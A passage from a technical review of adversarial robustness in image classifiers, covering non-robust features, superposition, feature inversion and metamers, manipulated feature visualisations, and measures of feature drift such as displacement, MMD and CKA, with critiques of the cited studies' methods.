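| Reaches the same target on a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the attacked images: gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: gives the class the rule assigns | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool their target network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. They exploit peculiarities of one network, and their effects can reasonably be called "noise". Nakkiran concludes that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". Engstrom and colleagues agree that both kinds of attack exist and say they never meant to claim otherwise. Even under ordinary PGD, the new network in this test classified images by their visible content more often than by the hidden patterns, so the effect was weaker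 than in the original experiment.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found another limit. They trained networks on images that contained mainly non-robust features, using four self-supervised methods. These methods learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. They then fitted a linear classifier to the learned features. With the worst method, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 30.7% of what the same method achieved with natural images. With images made from robust features, accuracy was at least 79.1% of the natural-image level. Li and colleagues call the non-robust patterns shortcuts, useful for one way of learning but not for others. This makes the patterns somewhat more like noise, but a pattern that helps only with labelled training can still cause errors in a classifier trained on labels.

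### Counting the features that an attack activates

Background activity in a feature map looks much the same whether it comes from a predictive pattern or a peculiarity of the network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from what it calls "adversarial bugs", and tries to measure how common each is.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a different mechanism. A layer with $n$ units can represent more than $n$ features if each feature is a direction in the layer's space and few are active at once, an arrangement called superposition. The directions then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Normally the effect is small. But if 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, an attacker can add 3 to "dog" by raising each of them by only 0.3.

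Gorton and Lewis counted active features in a ResNet-18 using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

| Stage of the network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Second | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Third | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Fourth | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. This is the best recent support for the noise reading, since it quantifies the extra activity that Xie and colleagues could only see. But the count could be inflated, because an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations may need more directions to describe unfamiliar ones. The single-step attack hardly changed the count in the last stage, so a normal count isn't a sign of safety. An attack that matches a guide's features closely should also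 give a count near the guide's, though Gorton and Lewis didn't test one.

Gorton and Lewis also offer an explanation for Ilyas and colleagues' result. If an attack activates many useful features that happen to overlap with the target, a new network can learn from those features. On this view, the extra activity consists of meaningful features in a combination that no natural image would produce. In small artificial networks, reducing superposition made attacks less harmful, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis can't control superposition in a real network, so they don't know how much of its vulnerability superposition causes. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features because these interfere most with the others and add most to the loss under attack.

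Non-robust features can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. A standard network's features may therefore misrepresent clean images too. If so, the features of clean images are a poor reference for judging those of attacked images.

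### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, examine which features a network relies on as adversarial training proceeds. They call a feature cross-class if several classes share it, like the wheels of automobiles and trucks, and class-specific if only one class has it.

Their measure starts from the penultimate features $g(x)$ and the final layer's weights $W$. For an image of class $i$, they list how much each feature adds to that class's logit:

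$$A_i(x) = (g_1(x)W_{i1}, \ldots, g_n(x)W_{in})$$

They average these lists over the attacked test images of each class and compute the cosine similarity between each pair of classes. Suppose wheels, a car roof and a cargo bed contribute (3, 2, 0) for automobiles and (3, 0, 2) for trucks. The similarity is then 0.69. If the contribution of wheels drops to 1 for both classes, the similarity falls to 0.20.

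On CIFAR-10, the network was most robust at epoch 108 of 200. Similarity between classes rose until then but had fallen considerably by the end of training, as had accuracy on attacked test images. Wei and colleagues suggest that wheels help at first because they separate vehicles from animals. But a wheel on an automobile also raises the "truck" logit, which later keeps the training loss from falling further. In their account, the network then relies more on class-specific features and loses robustness on new images.

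Training with soft labels, which give some probability to related classes, largely prevented both declines. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Soft labels directly train a network to treat related classes as similar, so the similarity could rise even if shared features did nothing for robustness.

Wei and colleagues also show Grad-CAM heat maps for attacked images that the most robust version of the network classified correctly and the final version got wrong. For an automobile, the earlier, more robust version's heat map covers most of the car, including a wheel, while the final version's covers only the roof. In other examples, the final version's map narrows to a horse's mane or a deer's antlers. In all of these, the final version's activity is still on a part of the object that distinguishes its class, so checking for noise in the background would not reveal a problem.

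## Reconstructing images from the features of robust networks

Sabour and colleagues could give a picture of a car nearly the same features as a picture of a dog without visibly changing the car picture. A similar search on an adversarially trained network produces an image that resembles the dog. This is the strongest evidence that robustness and meaningful features go together. There is also some evidence for the reverse, since training a network to have gradients that look meaningful to people makes it more robust. But in the one study that asked people to identify images built from networks' features, more robust adversarially trained networks did not reliably give more recognisable images.

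### The inversion problem

Feature inversion is a search for an image that gives a network the same features as some target photograph. If $h(x)$ stands for the penultimate-layer features of the target $x$, the search looks for an image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2$$

Reconstruction starts from random noise or an unrelated photograph and changes the pixels step by step to bring the image's features closer to those of a target image, while the network's weights stay fixed. Sabour and colleagues solved the same problem but limited how much each pixel could change. If features recorded the content of a picture as people see it, any image with matching features would show similar content.

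*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared normally and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. Adversarial training used seven PGD steps and an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, which allows an average change of about 2 levels per colour value in an image of the usual size. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under 20 steps of PGD at the same budget. Running 100 steps made little difference.

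| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, normal | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet, normal | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

With the normally trained networks, inversion matched the target's features, but the result often still looked like the starting image. The adversarially trained networks produced images that resembled the target, whatever the starting image. This also worked for photographs from classes absent from the training data. The features of the Restricted ImageNet network therefore contain more than it needs to tell nine kinds of animal apart. Engstrom and colleagues also averaged the features of two photographs and inverted the average. The robust network gave a plausible intermediate image, without the double-exposure effect that comes from averaging pixels.

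They also repeated the search with a limit on how far the image could move from its starting point. In the normally trained network, a small move brought the image's features close to the target's. In the robust network, the features stayed far from the target's until the limit was much larger than the training limit of 3. Adversarial training had therefore changed the features well outside the norm balls it covered.

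Earlier inversion methods usually added a preference for smooth or natural-looking images. Engstrom and colleagues left this out because such a preference makes it hard to tell whether the visible content comes from the network or the method. They judged by eye how closely the reconstructions resembled the original images.

### Why a robust network should give recognisable images

Their explanation is that adversarial training pushes a network towards the features people use by forcing it to ignore small changes that people also ignore.

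A simple case makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, $w \cdot x$. The smallest change that raises it by an amount $d$ is

$$\delta = \frac{d}{\|w\|_2^2} \, w$$

so the search adds a multiple of the weight pattern $w$ to the image. Whether we can see the change depends on how large that multiple is and what $w$ looks like.

The earlier unit adds up 1,000 colour values to detect a faint pattern, and its total is −10 for cats and +10 for dogs. A second unit of the same kind could detect bold stripes instead, with a total of −300 for one animal and +300 for another. Changing a cat image until the first unit's total matches a dog's takes a change of 0.02 per colour value, or about 5 levels out of 255, which is hard to see. Moving the second unit's total from −300 to +300 takes a change of 0.6 per value, or 153 levels, so the search has to add the stripes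 to the image.

An attack at 8/255 was enough to reverse the first unit but would hardly affect the second. Adversarial training therefore makes a network rely less on units like the first, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. Reconstructing an image from the trained network's features then means matching units like the second.

Recognisable reconstructions are not a general test of robustness. A network whose features are the same for every image is perfectly stable, but an inversion that starts from noise returns the noise. If the features are a copy of the pixels, inversion recovers the photograph exactly, but a classifier that uses those features may still be easy to fool. A good reconstruction is more informative when it comes from a late layer, which has discarded most of the detail, in a network that classifies accurately.

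### A diagnostic for adversarial distillation

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) used inversion to study why some robust networks make bad teachers. In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on attacked images and learns to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher. Surprisingly, a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student.

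Lee and Chung first sorted the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 by difficulty. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods and ten random seeds per method, and attacked every image with ten steps of PGD. All 60 networks classified the same 21,899 images correctly and the same 5,217 incorrectly. They call these groups "learnable" and "unlearnable", but the second label depends on the network and the perturbation budget. The smaller MobileNet-V2 had 8,979 unlearnable images, and a large WideResNet had 1,559. With a budget of 2/255 instead of 8/255, the ResNet-18 had 38 unlearnable images.

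Lee and Chung then inverted a ResNet-18 student's features for attacked images from both groups, starting from random noise and taking 5,000 steps. Reconstructions of learnable images showed clear objects, while those of unlearnable images showed noise or distorted shapes. They take this as visual evidence that the student can't extract robust features from the unlearnable images.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the choice of images makes the contrast less surprising. The networks misclassify every unlearnable image under attack, so the features of these images were unlikely to give a clear picture of the true class. It would be more informative to add images that most of the 60 networks get right but this student gets wrong. A bad reconstruction can also mean that the search stopped too far from the target's features, so each picture should come with the remaining feature distance.

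The same paper has better evidence from training. When Lee and Chung gave the unlearnable images random labels, a network still fitted nearly all of them, and its accuracy on attacked test images rose and fell much as before. Giving random labels to the same number of learnable images did serious damage. The network therefore seems to memorise the unlearnable images without learning much that helps with new ones.

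A student is less likely to memorise these images if its teacher is uncertain about them. Across five distillation methods, students of an uncertain teacher averaged 50.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.68% for students of a confident teacher, even though the confident teacher was itself more robust (66.10% compared with 57.71%). The two teachers differ in other ways, but Lee and Chung found the same relationship between uncertainty and student accuracy across a larger set of teachers. Inversion helped to illustrate the study's hypothesis, which the training experiments then tested.

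### Training for gradients that look meaningful

If robust networks tend to have meaningful features, a network trained to have meaningful features might be robust. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested a version of this idea using gradients. The gradient of a class's logit with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which to change an image to raise that logit. Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned when following them adds visible features of the class. Adversarially trained networks have such gradients, but in normally trained networks, following the gradient mostly adds what looks like noise.

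Ganz and colleagues trained networks only on clean images, with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{c} \left[ 1 - \cos\left( \nabla_x f_c(x), \, g_c(x) \right) \right]$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, $f_c$ is the logit for class $c$, and $g_c(x)$ is the target direction for the gradient of $f_c$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term.

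Since nobody knows the ideal direction, they tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the image towards an example of the class, which is either one arbitrary training image, the average of all the class's images, or the most similar image from a sample. The fourth comes from a diffusion model. The model estimates how to change a slightly noisy image $x_t$ to make it more probable as a picture of class $c$, and how to make it more probable as a picture of anything. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part specific to the class:

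$$\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$$

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks use AutoAttack, one with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and the other with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
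| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Gradients towards the most similar image | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

These are large gains for networks trained without attacked images. Ganz and colleagues describe the diffusion version as comparable to adversarial training. That is fair for the $\ell_2$ attack, but under the $\ell_\infty$ attack the diffusion version is nearly 14 points behind the network trained for that attack. Their baseline is also rather weak. It scores four to seven points below the adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks in the channel suppression tests.

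Gradient alignment did better than adversarial training in two other settings. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, it gave 43.53% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. With a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it gave 61.02% under the $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 42.99%. Adversarial training is known to need a lot of data, so both settings favour gradient alignment. Ganz and colleagues also added the extra term to TRADES, which raised accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

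It isn't obvious why this should work, because the extra term constrains the gradient only at the training images, not in the rest of the norm ball, and the cosine ignores the gradient's length. A toy example suggests part of the answer. Ganz and colleagues placed points from two classes at intervals along a line in a plane. A normally trained network had a decision boundary close to the points and 0% accuracy under PGD. Training the gradients to point towards the nearest example of the other class moved the boundary away from the points and raised accuracy to 75.5%.

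It is less certain that the gradients help *because* they look meaningful to people. Pointing every gradient for a class towards one arbitrary photograph gave 46.63% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, although these directions look like two pictures faintly overlaid. Perhaps any consistent, large-scale pattern would provide much of the benefit. Replacing the class photographs with smooth random patterns would test this.

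Ganz and colleagues also raised $\lambda$ and found that the gradients looked better and the networks became more robust. They judged the gradients by eye because there is no accepted measure of perceptual alignment. A larger $\lambda$ also constrains the network more strongly in general, which could improve robustness by itself.

### Asking people to recognise the images

In all of these studies, the researchers themselves judged the pictures. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) instead reports experiments with 270 people. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image that gives some layer of a network nearly the same activations as a natural image. Feature inversion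 from noise produces such images.

Feather and colleagues chose 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, chairs and clocks. For each network and layer, they started from noise and spent 24,000 steps reducing the distance between the two sets of activations, divided by the size of the photograph's activations. They kept a metamer only if it passed two checks:

- its activations matched the photograph's better than those of randomly paired images did, on three different measures
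- the network put it in the same category as the photograph

Each participant saw an image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Nobody saw both a photograph and its metamer, so participants couldn't use one to identify the other.

People recognised about 89% of natural photographs in a laboratory pilot, and did at least as well online. They also recognised metamers from the early layers of most networks. But for normally trained networks, they recognised fewer metamers from later layers and were close to guessing at the last ones, even though the networks still classified those metamers correctly. Networks trained without labels, or on much larger datasets, gave similar results.

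Adversarial training made metamers from late layers significantly easier to recognise in every network tested, though they remained harder to recognise than natural photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Feather and colleagues also made the search for metamers favour smooth images on a normally trained network, which helped people recognise them, but less than adversarial training did. The experiments support what Engstrom and colleagues saw by eye, and smoothness alone doesn't explain it.

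### How closely recognisability tracks robustness

Feather and colleagues then compared how often people recognised a network's last-layer metamers with how robust the network was. They measured robustness by averaging the network's accuracy under attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, then dividing by its clean accuracy. Across 26 networks, the rank correlation was 0.73.

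Most of that correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. If one group scores high on both measures and the other scores low on both, the combined data will show a strong correlation even if there is none within either group. Feather and colleagues therefore tested 25 adversarially trained networks from a public robustness benchmark. These varied a lot in robustness and recognisability, but the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

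With 25 networks, that result is imprecise. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But recognisability would be a poor way to choose the more robust of two adversarially trained networks.

A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, supports the same conclusion. One version blurs its feature maps before shrinking them, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's visual cortex and adds noise to their output during training. Both were more robust than the original by about the same amount, but people recognised the first network's metamers much more often than the second's. The improvement was mainly in the intermediate layers.

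Feather and colleagues explain how a network can resist adversarial examples and still have metamers that people can't recognise. An unrecognisable metamer is the reverse of an adversarial example, because the network treats it as the same as the original image and people don't. Adversarial training directly penalises errors on adversarial examples, but its loss doesn't require the network to respond differently when an image has turned into noise, so any improvement in how recognisable the metamers are is a side effect.

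Other networks also mostly failed to recognise metamers from normally trained networks, but they recognised those from adversarially trained ones more often. How often other networks recognised a set of metamers closely predicted how often people did. Researchers could therefore use a panel of networks to screen reconstructions before paying for a human study, which would be better than choosing examples by eye.

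### Changing a visualisation without changing the network

Feature visualisation is closely related to inversion, but it searches for an image that activates one unit as strongly as possible, with no target photograph. When Engstrom and colleagues tried this on their robust networks, raising a single feature in the penultimate layer produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, from many different starting images. In normally trained networks, it mostly produced patterns that people could not interpret.

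Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such pictures can be completely unrelated to how a network handles ordinary images. They built a small circuit that switches between two existing units. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts, and a separate classifier $E$ outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that appear during visualisation. The new unit computes

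$$A = \max(0, \, D - kE) + \max(0, \, F - k(1 - E))$$

where $k$ is a large constant. If $D = 2$, $F = 5$ and $k = 100$, the unit outputs 5 for a natural photograph, because the first term is zero. For a synthetic image with the same values it outputs 2, because the second term is zero. The unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but anyone who visualises it gets a picture of a doughnut.

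The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Its task is easy because visualisation starts from noise and never produces images that look much like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues put the circuit in front of every output of the ImageNet network Inception-V1, and could make the visualisations show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.15% to 68.74%.

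Their second method needs no classifier. They added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero for natural images and respond only to the unusually strong activations that visualisation produces. Visualising any of the 512 channels in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Few designers of defences would tamper with their own networks like this, so the more relevant result is a sanity check on an unmodified Inception-V1. If the visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured the similarity of activations at each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 for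 the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

They also proved that better searching alone can't solve the problem. The images that activate a unit most and least don't determine its response to other images. Two units might share these extremes but respond to the same ordinary photograph with 0.1 and 0.9. The proof covers neural networks in general. But if we know that a unit's response changes slowly enough as the image changes, we can at least tell whether its response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Adversarial training may slow these changes in practice, but it doesn't provide a proven limit on how fast the response can change.

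Geirhos and colleagues did not test inversion, which has the advantage of targeting the full set of features of a real photograph. But the search still produces synthetic images, so a switch like theirs could probably mislead it too. Feather and colleagues also found that when a metamer matched a photograph's features at a late layer, its activations in earlier layers generally still differed from the photograph's.

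Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore ideas, not to confirm them, and running their check on any new method. Someone who offers reconstructions as evidence for a defence could run a similar check by reporting how similar the earlier layers' activations are for each photograph and its reconstruction.

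## Comparing feature drift with accuracy in 48 networks

Researchers can judge a defence by how much accuracy it loses under attack or by how far the attack moves its features. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks to compare the two methods in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*. The methods rank the defences in the same order when all the networks face the same attacks. The paper instead reported that the networks losing the least accuracy had the least stable features, which would make stable features a poor guide to robustness, but it had measured accuracy against a different attack for each defence.

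### The networks and the attacks

The networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Each has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, with no convolutions. Each was trained on only 1,000 images. Three had ordinary training. The other 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets, with three random seeds for each combination.

All three attacks use the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels, but they scale it differently:

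$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}(g), \qquad \delta_{\ell_2} = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta_{\ell_\infty} = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget. The attack that Ismalej and colleagues call $\ell_\infty$ changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full budget. If the gradient for four pixels is (4, 1, −0.4, 0.2) and the budget is 0.03, FGSM adds (0.03, 0.03, −0.03, 0.03), while the $\ell_\infty$ attack adds (0.03, 0.0075, −0.003, 0.0015). Both changes lie in the same norm ball, but the second is much smaller overall.

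The budgets for these two attacks ran from 2/255 to 32/255. The $\ell_2$ attack has its own scale, from 0.125 to 2.

### Three measures of drift

Ismalej and colleagues compared the penultimate-layer features of 1,000 clean test images, $h_i$, with those of the attacked copies, $h_i'$. Their normalised displacement is

$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|h_i' - h_i\|_2}{\mathrm{median}_{i \neq j} \, \|h_i - h_j\|_2}$$

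The numerator is the average distance an attack moves an image's features, and the denominator is the typical distance between the features of two clean images. Liao and colleagues had divided by the size of the features instead, so adding a constant to every feature would lower their score but leave this one unchanged.

Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is among their ten nearest clean neighbours. These measures can differ from accuracy. Suppose, for example, that a network has one feature and classifies an image as a 7 if the feature is above 5 and as a 1 otherwise. We use only four images, so we count only the nearest neighbour instead of ten.

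| | Clean | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Another 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| A handwritten 7 | 10 | 11.8 | 10 |
| Another 7 | 13 | 14.8 | 13 |
| Normalised displacement | – | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Neighbour recovery | – | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The median distance between clean images is 9, so attack A has a relative displacement of 1.8/9 = 0.2. On average, it moves the features more than twice as far as attack B does. It leaves half of the images nearest to the wrong clean image but causes no errors, while attack B causes an error by moving one image slightly past the decision boundary.

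The third measure, maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, asks whether the clean and attacked features form the same overall distribution:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(h_i, h_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(h'_i, h'_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(h_i, h'_j)$$

The kernel $k(u,v) = \exp(-\gamma\|u-v\|_2^2)$ is close to 1 for points near each other and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two sets overlap completely, the three terms cancel. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, Ismalej and colleagues shuffled the clean and attacked labels 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled sets differed at least as much as the original ones.

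MMD ignores which attacked image came from which clean one. If an attack swapped features one for one between images of 3s and images of 8s, MMD would be zero even though the network got all of those images wrong.

### The reported disagreement

The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks lost the least accuracy when each network faced the attack it had trained on. But at the three highest budgets they also had the largest average displacement (0.095, 0.153 and 0.233) and the lowest neighbour recovery (0.77, 0.55 and 0.30). The FGSM-trained networks had the most stable features, followed by the $\ell_2$-trained ones. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that defences can rank in opposite ways on accuracy and stability.

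The accuracy figures come from three tests of unequal difficulty. At a budget of 8/255, the undefended networks lost 23.2 points of accuracy to FGSM and only 5.5 to the $\ell_\infty$ attack. The average $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation was 0.67 for FGSM and 0.16 for the $\ell_\infty$ attack. A network trained on the weaker attack and tested only on it will score well even if it has learned little.

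The displacement and recovery figures, however, are averages over all three attacks. The comparison is therefore between accuracy on an easy test and stability on a mixture of easy and hard ones.

### The same attacks for every network

The study's appendix gives accuracy for every combination of network and attack. The table shows the loss in accuracy at the highest budget, in percentage points, and adds the average over the three attacks.

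| Training | FGSM | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 80.1 | 38.0 | 67.9 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 47.0 | 10.2 | 29.9 |
| $\ell_2$ | 41.2 | 39.8 | 13.9 | 31.6 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 72.1 | 66.6 | 17.3 | 52.0 |

The FGSM-trained networks have the lowest average loss, followed by the $\ell_2$-trained, the $\ell_\infty$-trained and the undefended ones. Average displacement gives the same order. The two measures also agree on the order at the next two smaller budgets.

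Even under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, the networks trained on it lost more accuracy than the other defended networks did. Their accuracy under that attack (74.1%) was only slightly lower than that of the other two groups (75.6% and 75.8%) because they started from a higher clean accuracy. The likely reason they had no advantage is that the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks move the pixels in the same direction and differ only in distance. At the highest budget, the average perturbation length was 1.50 for the $\ell_2$ attack and 0.64 for the $\ell_\infty$ attack, so the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks were trained on perturbations less than half as large.

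The disagreement also disappears if we measure drift under each network's own attack. Under those attacks, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks had a displacement of 0.133 at the highest budget, compared with 0.206 for the FGSM-trained ones. The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks are both more accurate and more stable when each network faces its own attack. When all of them face FGSM, the FGSM-trained networks do better on both measures.

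Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the attacks were unequal and see this as a reason to measure features, since they applied their feature measures to every attack. But their appendix also reports accuracy under every attack. Unequal attacks are a good reason to test each defence against more than its own attack, but they don't show that features reveal something accuracy misses.

Their narrower claim, that the two measures change by different amounts, holds up better. Under FGSM at the highest budget, the results were:

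| Training | Accuracy loss | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.856 | 0.414 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.721 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 0.326 | 0.206 |

Compared with ordinary training, $\ell_\infty$ training reduced displacement by 28% but the loss of accuracy by only 16%. FGSM training reduced displacement by 50% and the loss of accuracy by 62%. Accuracy changes only when features cross a decision boundary, so a defence can reduce displacement considerably and still leave most images on the wrong side.

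### Small networks, single steps and an embedding

These results may not carry over to larger networks. The undefended networks in this study were only 89.3% accurate on clean digits, and the largest perturbation budget, about 0.125, is less than half the 0.3 that researchers usually allow on MNIST. Ismalej and colleagues plan to extend the work to convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

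The single-step attacks are a more serious limitation because they may make the FGSM-trained networks look better than they are. A 2022 abstract in Five AI's *Research Publications* describes how, during single-step training, a network can suddenly lose all its robustness within a few iterations. The FGSM-trained networks here may have the milder problem of partly overfitting to FGSM, as one of Mądry and colleagues' networks did. At the highest budget, FGSM did more damage than the $\ell_2$ attack to the undefended networks, but less to the FGSM-trained ones. A longer PGD attack could lower the FGSM-trained networks' accuracy and increase their displacement.

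Ismalej and colleagues also took their main measurements after reducing the 64 features to three coordinates with M-PHATE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data. It links each point to its neighbours in a graph and then places well-connected points close together. Here, the graph also links each clean image to its attacked copy, with weight

$$w_i = \exp\left(-(d_i/\sigma)^2\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the two and $\sigma$ is the average of these distances. Because $\sigma$ adapts to the attack, the graph discards some of the information that the study sets out to measure. If an attack shifted every image's features by the same vector, all the weights would be about 0.37 whether the vector was short or long, and the embedding would be the same.

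The embedding changed some results a great deal. For undefended networks under FGSM at 16/255, neighbour recovery was 87.4% in the original 64 features and 24.7% in the embedding. The original features would be a better basis for the main results. They also support the comparison in which each network faces the attack it was trained against. At 16/255, displacement in the original features was 0.072 for the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks and 0.145 for the FGSM-trained ones.

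M-PHATE also plotted how the features of clean images changed over 50 epochs of training. At 16/255, the plot for the FGSM-trained network closely resembled the one for the undefended network, although under FGSM attack the FGSM-trained network was 72.1% accurate and the undefended network 29.6%.

### Centred kernel alignment

Larger studies usually compare features with a similarity score. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing layers and networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two tables of features for the same images, with one row per image and one column per feature, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version is

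$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when both tables treat the same pairs of images as similar. If each table has only one feature, CKA is the squared correlation between them. The tables can have different numbers of columns, so CKA can compare layers of different widths, which normalised displacement can't.

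*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compared clean and attacked features at every layer of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and of ResNet-50 networks on two subsets of ImageNet. In normally trained networks, the similarity was high for up to the first third of the layers and fell to nearly zero by the end. In adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until about the last ten layers.

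Those robust networks were still easy to fool. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly, but only 44.2% of attacked ones. Its number of correct answers fell by about half under attack, even though CKA stayed high through most of the network. Either small differences in the early layers grew near the end, or CKA did not measure differences that mattered.

In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) found the same contrast between standard and robust networks with three training methods, including one without labels. Raising the attack budget during adversarial training made the features of clean and attacked inputs more similar, especially in late layers. They conclude that greater similarity improves robustness, but the experiment doesn't show this, because a larger budget could raise similarity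 and robustness separately.

Studies disagree about whether adversarial training makes a network's layers more alike. Cianfarani and colleagues found that it made distant layers much more similar, as did Ghofrani and colleagues. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022), Huang, Tao and colleagues found less similarity between shallow and deep layers in an adversarially trained ResNet-20. Huang, Tao and colleagues used attacked images and Cianfarani and colleagues used clean ones, but Ghofrani and colleagues saw the increase with both. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) uses another version of the similarity score, which compares how features respond to small changes around each image. By that measure, adversarial training made a network's layers differ more.

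### How CKA can mislead

CKA can be low between two sets of features that work equally well. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took the features of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and moved some of them in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA between the original and altered features dropped towards zero, although the same linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both. Moving the features of a single image far enough also made CKA very low. Irrelevant noise can have a similar effect, according to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that CKA is sensitive to duplicated features.

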